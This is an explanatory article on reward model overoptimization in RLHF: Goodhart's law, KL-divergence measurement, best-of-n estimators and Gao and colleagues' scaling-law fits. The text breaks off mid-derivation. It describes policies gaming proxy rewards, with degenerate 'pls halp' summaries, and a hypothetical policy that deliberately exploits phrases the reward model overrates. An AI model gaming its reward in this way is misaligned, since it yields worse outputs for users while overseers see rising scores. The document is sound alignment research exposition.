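# Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization and the measurement of Goodhart's law

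## Goodhart's law and reward models before 2022

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would choose. Raising the score improves the responses up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This failure is called reward model overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics. For years researchers had seen it happen but could not say how much optimization was too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted curves to the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

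Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." He was writing about relationships between economic quantities. For example, a central bank might notice that two quantities move together, start steering one in order to move the other, and find that they no longer move together.

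The best-known version of Goodhart's law came about twenty years after Goodhart's original remark, and he did not write it. In a 1996 book chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin gave the name "Goodhart's law" to the claim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell had made much the same point about social indicators before any of them. Strathern's wording covers almost any disappointment with a metric, so it is looser than Goodhart's, which requires a relationship to break down.

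Language model developers encounter Goodhart's law because they cannot practically optimize their real objective directly. An OpenAI blog post on the mathematics of the problem gives "How helpful is this response?" as a typical objective. A person has to read each response carefully to answer that question, and training would require far too many answers. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human answers and optimize for its score instead.

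### The training pipeline

This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a four-step version of it at OpenAI to produce short summaries of Reddit posts.

1. Demonstrations. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate responses that people wrote, in this case the summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. This gives the initial policy. "Policy" means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses: for each prompt, it assigns some probability to every possible response.
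2. Comparisons. Paid labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.
3. Reward model. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, add an output that produces a single number, and train it on the comparisons.
4. Optimization. A reinforcement learning algorithm (here PPO, which updates the policy in small steps) changes the policy so that its responses get higher scores.

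In the third step, training minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a three-point lead to 95%.

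This score is the proxy reward, and in the summarization work it is a decent proxy with visible faults. When people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about three-quarters of the time. The smaller reward model's score rose about two-thirds of the time when Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice.

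An optimizer will find faults like these, so the fourth step usually includes a brake. The policy receives not the bare score but

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the initial one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the brake. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the extra term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model had training data.

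### Distance from the initial policy

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm in that formula is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the initial policy to the current one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, one short and one long, and training raises the long one's probability from 50% to 90%. The divergence from the initial policy is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the long response had started at 1%, the divergence would be about 3.8 nats. KL divergence can serve as a rough gauge of how much optimization has taken place because making a rare response common produces a much larger divergence than making a common one a bit more common.

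The simplest way to optimize a proxy reward involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from the initial policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. The divergence then follows from n alone, as long as no two responses tie:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 8 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the original policy, choosing from 64 gives 3.2, and choosing from 512 gives 5.2. Each doubling of the number of samples adds less than 0.7 nats, so large divergences are impractical. OpenAI estimates that 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every answer. Reinforcement learning reaches such divergences easily, but the same divergence does not produce the same improvement under both methods. When Stiennon and colleagues matched policies from the two methods on average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of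 similar quality, yet the policy from reinforcement learning had moved farther from its starting point.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law does not specify a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and selects for high values of $M$.

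The regressional type requires only that $M$ equal $G$ plus a random error. If a reward model scores a hundred summaries with this kind of error, the top-scoring summary is probably good, but the error probably also raised its score, so the score overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest type to beat: "just use Bayes!" These claims are compatible. Someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them correctly, but discounting does not identify a better summary that noise pushed into second place.

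Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will score length highly even at lengths where more words no longer help. They had seen real policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This type of failure can't be predicted from typical responses.

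Length can also mislead a reward model because it correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A policy can then increase its reward by adding words without adding information, which does not improve the answer.

Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. The usual example, possibly apocryphal, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In text generation, the equivalent would be a policy that figured out which phrases the reward model overrates and deliberately used them to pursue its own goal. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

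*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that "adversarial" in this list is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically right. If the errors in the scores are pure noise, the relationship between score and quality does not collapse, and harder selection still produces better summaries on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant also grant that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

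The regressional type is still useful because it separates quality lagging behind the score from quality falling, a distinction the adage doesn't make. Ordinary noise may fully explain a lag, but a fall needs another explanation, which could be noise with frequent extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) later proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between goal and measure. When very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure can harm the goal.

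### Measurements before October 2022

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that too much optimization against a reward model made summaries worse. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

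In the samples from that far end, about 250 nats from the initial policy, a post about a man who wants to take up gymnastics is summarized as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest", followed by three question marks. Summaries about a broken fridge and a secretive roommate follow nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, and most of the samples end with a plea for help ("pls halp"). That ending looks like an extreme form of the "What should I do?" weakness, though Stiennon and colleagues do not draw the connection. The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

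For comparison, the project's final policies were at 14 and 18 nats. OpenAI's blog post puts the usual turning point at around 10 nats in settings such as summarization. These figures are rules of thumb for particular reward models and can't be used to predict how a bigger reward model or more data would change them.

Stiennon and colleagues did measure how reward models improve with scale, but they measured accuracy on held-out comparisons. Doubling the training data raised this accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. However, held-out comparisons resemble the training data, and optimization leads away from it. They also showed that overoptimization can occur without a neural network, by running best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, against ROUGE, an old automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner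 and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward models.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the same effect at Anthropic without asking people to judge every policy. They split their comparison data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. Then they optimized policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a reward model from one half and tracked the score from the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, but in the run they highlight, the reward model being optimized gave higher scores than the other after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones.

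The test is clever and easy to run, but it can miss overoptimization. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers judging the same sort of text, so the two reward models may share some errors. If a policy exploits a shared error, the models' scores will not diverge. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. By reading outputs, they also noticed that many of their policies at an earlier stage responded to any expression of displeasure by recommending therapy. They attribute this to overoptimizing harmlessness while underoptimizing helpfulness.

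They also found that, for much of training, the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, which later work used as its horizontal axis. Near the initial policy, a small change in the policy changes the average reward in proportion, because the initial policy hasn't been optimized for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The divergence grows with the square of the change. In the two-response example, raising the probability of the long response from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% gives 0.082. Doubling the shift doubles the gain in reward but multiplies the divergence by about four. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as long as the changes stay small.

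That linear relationship concerns the proxy reward, so it doesn't show where real quality starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring real quality many times during training. Bai and colleagues say the proper way to do this is to save the policy at intervals and have crowdworkers compare the versions. They did this for some runs, but turned to the split-data test because fresh human comparisons "can be slow and expensive."

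Measuring overoptimization with human labelers would be expensive. Preferences are noisy; Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time on the training data. Estimating a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with ten points takes roughly 25,000. A law that covers the reward model's size needs a curve for each size, and eight sizes would take about 200,000 comparisons. That is about three times the whole dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released, which had itself taken thousands of labeler hours. Nobody had paid for such a measurement by October 2022, and Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers.

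## Measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward

Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a reward model, whose score for a response they call the gold reward. This score can be computed for any response and, within the experiment, is by definition the response's true quality. They trained other reward models to imitate the gold one, optimized policies against the imitations, and recorded both scores during optimization.

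### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues borrowed their setting from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained the language model GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The prompts ask for many kinds of tasks. The procedure has five steps.

1. Make the initial policy by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on human demonstrations, going through the data twice. It has 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments and 6 billion in the rest.
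2. Sample two responses to the same prompt from the policy and score both with the gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The response with the higher gold score always gets the label "preferred". Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons and held out 10% of them for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller ones, but left them out because they barely beat chance at predicting the labels.
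4. Optimize the policy against one proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
5. At many points during the optimization, score the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model, average over prompts, and plot the averages against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

The reinforcement learning algorithm is again PPO (proximal policy optimization). In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses and the proxy scores them. PPO then makes words from responses that scored better than expected more likely, and words from those that scored worse less likely. A few lucky scores could change the policy a lot in one round, so PPO limits the incentive for large changes. At the setting Gao and colleagues used, once a word's probability has moved about 20% in the rewarded direction, PPO gives no more credit for moving it further.

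That limit applies to each round, so the policy can still move far from where it started over many rounds. A KL penalty usually limits the total distance, but Gao and colleagues set it to zero in every run except those that tested its effect. Without the penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore subtracted the initial policy's average score from each reward model's scores. Every curve then starts at zero, and a proxy reward of 0.8 is 0.8 above the initial policy's average.

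The noiseless labels also distort the proxy's units. If the gold model scores one response 0.2 higher than another, the logistic scale gives that response a 55% chance of being better, but the label records a certain win. Training on such labels inflates the proxy's score differences, because a bigger difference on any correctly ranked pair gives a smaller loss. If the proxy reward then climbs to 3 while the gold reward reaches 1, the policy may have exploited the proxy, or the proxy's unit may just be smaller.

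To remove this ambiguity, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted probabilities closest to the gold model's on a validation set. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, which they later considered unnecessary.

These adjustments were all made after the experiments had finished. Making them beforehand wouldn't have changed which responses best-of-n sampling picked, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which of n responses scores highest. It probably wouldn't have changed PPO's results either, because PPO's optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss. The adjustments therefore change how wide the gap between proxy and gold reward looks, but not the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks.

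### The distance that best-of-n sampling covers

The method for best-of-n sampling comes from an April 2022 post by Hilton and Gao for OpenAI. It measures two quantities, the average true reward of the optimized policy and that policy's KL divergence from the initial one. The post starts with an easy case, in which someone keeps sampling until a response falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability. For example, accepting only the top 1% of responses gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

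Best-of-n sampling is roughly like accepting only the top 1/n of responses, which suggests a divergence of log n. The exact value is smaller because the best of n responses falls outside the top 1/n about a third of the time.

To derive it, take one prompt and let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given response. If no two responses tie, a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between $u=0$ and $u=1$. The best of n draws lands below some value $t$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $t^n$. The winner's $u$ therefore has density $n u^{n-1}$, while a single draw has density 1. In other words, best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a response at position $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

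$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d, its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

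This formula does not depend on the reward model. Choosing among 64 responses gives the same divergence with a 3-million-parameter proxy as with a 3-billion-parameter one, so points for the same number of responses have the same horizontal position on every proxy's curve. PPO has no such formula, so one has to estimate its divergence from the policy's own samples.

A commenter on a forum post about the paper asked why it measured optimization with KL divergence, which isn't a true distance, instead of model size or the number of training episodes. Gao and colleagues replied mainly that earlier work had used KL divergence this way and that their analysis didn't need a true distance.

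### When the formula overstates the distance

The derivation assumes that ties never happen, but a language model can produce the same response twice, and identical responses always tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. It becomes exact in the limit as the probability of every individual response approaches zero.

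A simple example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. With n = 4, the better response wins 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With n = 64, the better response wins almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at its maximum of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats and keeps growing with n.

Real responses are usually long, so any particular one is very unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With n = 1,000 and no response likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. With n = 60,000 and the same $\delta$, the bound is 7.2 nats, which is too loose to be useful, although the actual error could be far smaller.

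The formula's errors matter mainly for short answers. Suppose the response with the highest proxy score has a probability of one in a thousand under the initial policy. Once n is well above a thousand, nearly every batch contains that response, and the divergence levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 10.0 at n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues found errors of this kind with Google's language model Gemma 9B. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at n of about 20.

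Gao and colleagues used the formula for all their best-of-n results, and their prompts include questions with short answers. Some of their points at large n are therefore probably plotted too far to the right, though the gold rewards at those points are unaffected. Beirami and colleagues call curves drawn this way conservative, because best-of-n sampling reaches each reward with no more divergence than the plot shows. Correcting the divergences would make best-of-n look better while the gold reward is still rising, but it would also move the peak left, so the decline may begin at a smaller divergence than the published curves suggest.

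Anyone repeating the experiment can check for this by recording how likely each selected response was under the initial policy. Beirami and colleagues use this probability to estimate the divergence. Their estimate stays near the usual formula for rare responses and levels off for common ones. They conjecture that, on average, it never falls below the true divergence. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

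### Estimating the gold reward from one batch of samples

The other quantity to measure is the average gold reward of the selected responses. It is very wasteful to estimate this by repeatedly drawing n responses and recording the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy reward. At n = 1,000, each repetition uses a thousand responses to produce one number, and none of them help with the estimate for n = 500.

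Gao and colleagues used a better estimator from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. It requires only one batch of N responses per prompt, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest. One sorts the batch by proxy reward, from worst to best, and imagines running best-of-n sampling on every possible subset of n responses. The response of rank i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such subsets out of $\binom{N}{n}$ in total, so the estimate is

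$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}} \, R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the gold reward of the response with proxy rank i. The estimate is unbiased because each subset is itself a fair random draw of n responses, and averaging over fair draws introduces no bias.

If four responses, ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the proxy gets the order mostly right but puts a mediocre response above the best one.

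| n | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.5 | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

This is a small example of overoptimization. Choosing between two responses raises the expected gold reward, mainly by getting rid of the worst one. Choosing among more responses makes the one that the proxy overrates more likely to be picked, so the expected gold reward falls while the expected proxy reward keeps rising.

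The table also shows that the estimator is less reliable when n is close to N. The response with the highest proxy reward has weight n/N, so it accounts for half the estimate when n is half of N and all of it when n equals N. The right-hand end of a best-of-n curve therefore depends on very few responses per prompt. Those few also influence all the nearby points, so one with an unusual gold reward shifts a whole stretch of the curve and leaves it looking smooth.

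*WebGPT* used the estimator for a slightly different purpose, to predict what people would prefer. Answers were scored by a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. The predictions were good up to n = 64. According to the paper, they should become too optimistic for large enough n, because hard selection eventually exploits the validation model too. This can't happen in the 2022 experiment, because the gold model supplied the labels for training the proxies and therefore defines the true reward.

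### One prompt is not enough

Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy has 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model has 12 million.

| n | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
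| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, as expected. The gold reward rises until the policy gives the right answer, drops when the answer changes to the tornado, and then climbs to its highest value at n = 30,000. Someone who tested only this riddle would report severe overoptimization if they stopped at n = 1,000 but none if they continued to 30,000. Gao and colleagues point out that individual questions don't follow the clean trend seen in the average over many questions.

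The last row is also odd because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, and most people would not. The gold reward is itself only a model's estimate of human judgement, and this experiment cannot detect errors in it.

Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise. If the gold rewards of selected responses have a standard deviation of about 1, as the rescaling roughly implies, the standard error of the average is 0.1 with 100 prompts, about 0.03 with 1,000, and 0.01 with 10,000. Gao and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used. Too few would make the peak hard to locate, because the curve is nearly flat there and small errors can move its highest point far along the horizontal axis.

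### Choices in a replication

The choice of gold model probably matters most. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. The experiment would then miss some overoptimization, for the same reason that Anthropic's split-data test can miss it.

In the version of the paper published in 2023, Gao and colleagues add a warning that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no gap, even if both scored responses badly.

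The experiment plausibly understates the problem, but the paper doesn't prove this. The gold model might also penalize things that people would have liked, which would make the experiment overstate the problem. Shared mistakes seem more likely when the proxy and gold models are so similar. Someone replicating the experiment could reduce them by using a gold model much larger than any of the proxies or from a different family.

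Noiseless labels make the proxies look better than they would be in practice. Human labelers often disagree, as the summarization work showed, so 90,000 human comparisons contain less information than 90,000 perfectly consistent ones. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but went back to fixed labels because the results were noisier. Fixed labels made their curves easier to fit but their setup less like real training. Later experiments on ensembles flipped 25% of the labels to simulate the disagreement.

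Compute limits how large n can be. Drawing 60,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts means generating 60 million responses, though every proxy can choose from the same batch. Stopping at n = 1,000 takes far less compute but covers only 5.9 nats of KL divergence. If a good proxy's gold reward peaks beyond that point, the experiment will show no overoptimization for that proxy.

PPO can optimize against the proxy much further than best-of-n sampling can, but it needs a separate training run for each proxy, and the result depends on the training settings. Gao and colleagues mostly kept the defaults and warn that other settings might produce different trends. A replicator who gets a different PPO curve will have trouble telling whether the reward model or the training setup caused the difference. Best-of-n sampling is the better place to start because it has no training settings.

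## Fitting the curves and reading them

Gao and colleagues now had gold rewards at many distances from the initial policy and looked for a formula that would describe them. They ended up with two, one for each method of optimization. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it is

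$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold reward above the initial policy's level. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to the measured points, and their values depend on the method and the size of the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper loss.

### Where the curves peak

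The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At that distance the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the peak gold reward is $\beta$ times the distance.

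| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Illustrative coefficients | α = 0.6, β = 0.12 | α = 1.0, β = 0.4 |
| Illustrative KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400) | about 20 nats |
| Illustrative gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 1.79 |
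| Illustrative KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | about 148 nats |

The coefficients in the table are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, so they can't be used to compare the two methods. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward.

The best-of-n peak is very flat. With these coefficients, choosing among 50 responses gives 90% of the peak reward, and so does choosing among 137,000, so misjudging the best n by a factor of ten loses little reward. The location of the reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the fit, because $\alpha/\beta$ sits inside an exponential. If the true $\beta$ is 0.36 instead of 0.4, the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 nats to 35, while the same 10% error moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7.

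A caption in the paper's preprint gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n gold score, but by the algebra above, this is the distance at which the maximum occurs. With the illustrative coefficients, $\alpha/2\beta$ is 2.5, while the maximum score is 0.75.

### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different ones on their curves, so a good fit to those curves is weak evidence. They tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They report that the formula extrapolated well, and they call this a true advance prediction. The extrapolation was short, though, because sixty times as many samples raise $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2.

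Gao et al. tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and comparing the result with the rest. This is a weaker test than predicting unseen data, because they had already seen the complete curves when they chose the formula.

Their main complaint about the reinforcement learning formula is that its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. They tried two alternatives without this problem.

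- $d(\alpha - \beta \log(1 + d))$ has slope $\alpha$ at the origin, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would add a third coefficient.
- $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, a power law, also has slope $\alpha$ at the origin and a third coefficient, $\gamma$. The best fits had small values of $\gamma$.

A power law with a small exponent $\gamma$ is almost the same curve as the logarithmic formula, with the coefficients rearranged, because $(d^\gamma - 1)/\gamma$ approaches $\log d$ as $\gamma$ approaches zero. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the best-of-n formula, so the two formulas belong to one family. Fitting the power law to the reinforcement learning data pushed $\gamma$ towards zero.

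It isn't clear how strongly this kind of data can favour one formula in the family over another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the logarithmic formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model and found that a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

Neither formula works well for the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues expected the best-of-n proxy scores to be linear in $d$, but the scores curve slightly and a straight line fit them badly. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave a much smaller $\beta$ under best-of-n sampling, and for both methods the fits predicted scores that were too low at larger distances. This is inconvenient for developers because they can see only the proxy reward during training, and they can't use the fitted laws to work out how large the gap between the proxy and gold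 rewards should be.

### Why the square root appears

For very small changes to the policy, the reward should grow in proportion to $d$. Over larger distances, it can grow at most in proportion to $d$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for Gaussian-distributed rewards.

It starts from an inequality that holds for any policy $\pi$, initial policy $\pi_0$ and function $f$ of the response:

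$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{f}\right]$$

It holds because the last average equals the average over $\pi$ of $e^{f}\pi_0/\pi$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Here the average of the logarithm is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$ minus the KL divergence.

Now suppose that rewards under the initial policy are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the KL divergence, and choose $f = t(R - \mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For a Gaussian, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing the inequality by $t$ gives

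$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every $t$, so the tightest version uses the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The result is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$$

If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, it can rise by at most 2 at 2 nats of divergence and by at most 4 at 8 nats, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. Shifting a Gaussian upwards by $m$ without changing its shape reaches this limit, because the shift produces a divergence of exactly $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 3.24, and the limit at the corresponding 5.9 nats is 3.44.

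*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The bound covers both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and no training algorithm can beat it. Heavier tails allow faster growth. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a best-of-n bound that grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ describes how quickly the tails thin out. Gaussian tails have $\theta = 2$, which gives the square root, and exponential tails have $\theta = 1$, which makes the bound roughly proportional to the KL divergence. The square root on the horizontal axis therefore comes from the reward distribution and would not suit every reward model.

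The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, so the reinforcement learning formula must fail near the origin. If gold rewards are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, $R/d$ can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, but the formula gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta\log d$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. With the illustrative coefficients of 1.0 and 0.4, the formula exceeds the bound when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Nobody would stop training that early, so the error has little effect on a single run.

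It matters more for a prediction about retraining the reward model. Developers often collect new comparisons partway through training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues consider $k$ such rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up. The gold reward is then

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. At the 20-nat peak of the illustrative curve, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. But the predicted benefit keeps growing with $k$ because shorter rounds move closer to the origin, where the formula's slope is far too steep. By 13 rounds the prediction exceeds what any method could achieve at that distance with Gaussian rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can only hold up to some number of rounds. They do not know what that number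 is.

### What alpha and beta might measure

Gao and colleagues also interpret the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart failure. They connect $\alpha$ with the regressional type, which comes from noise in the proxy, and $\beta$ mainly with the extremal type.

The regressional part starts from a formula. Let the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, and let the proxy reward be $X + Z$. Among responses with a proxy reward of $c$, the average gold reward is

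$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

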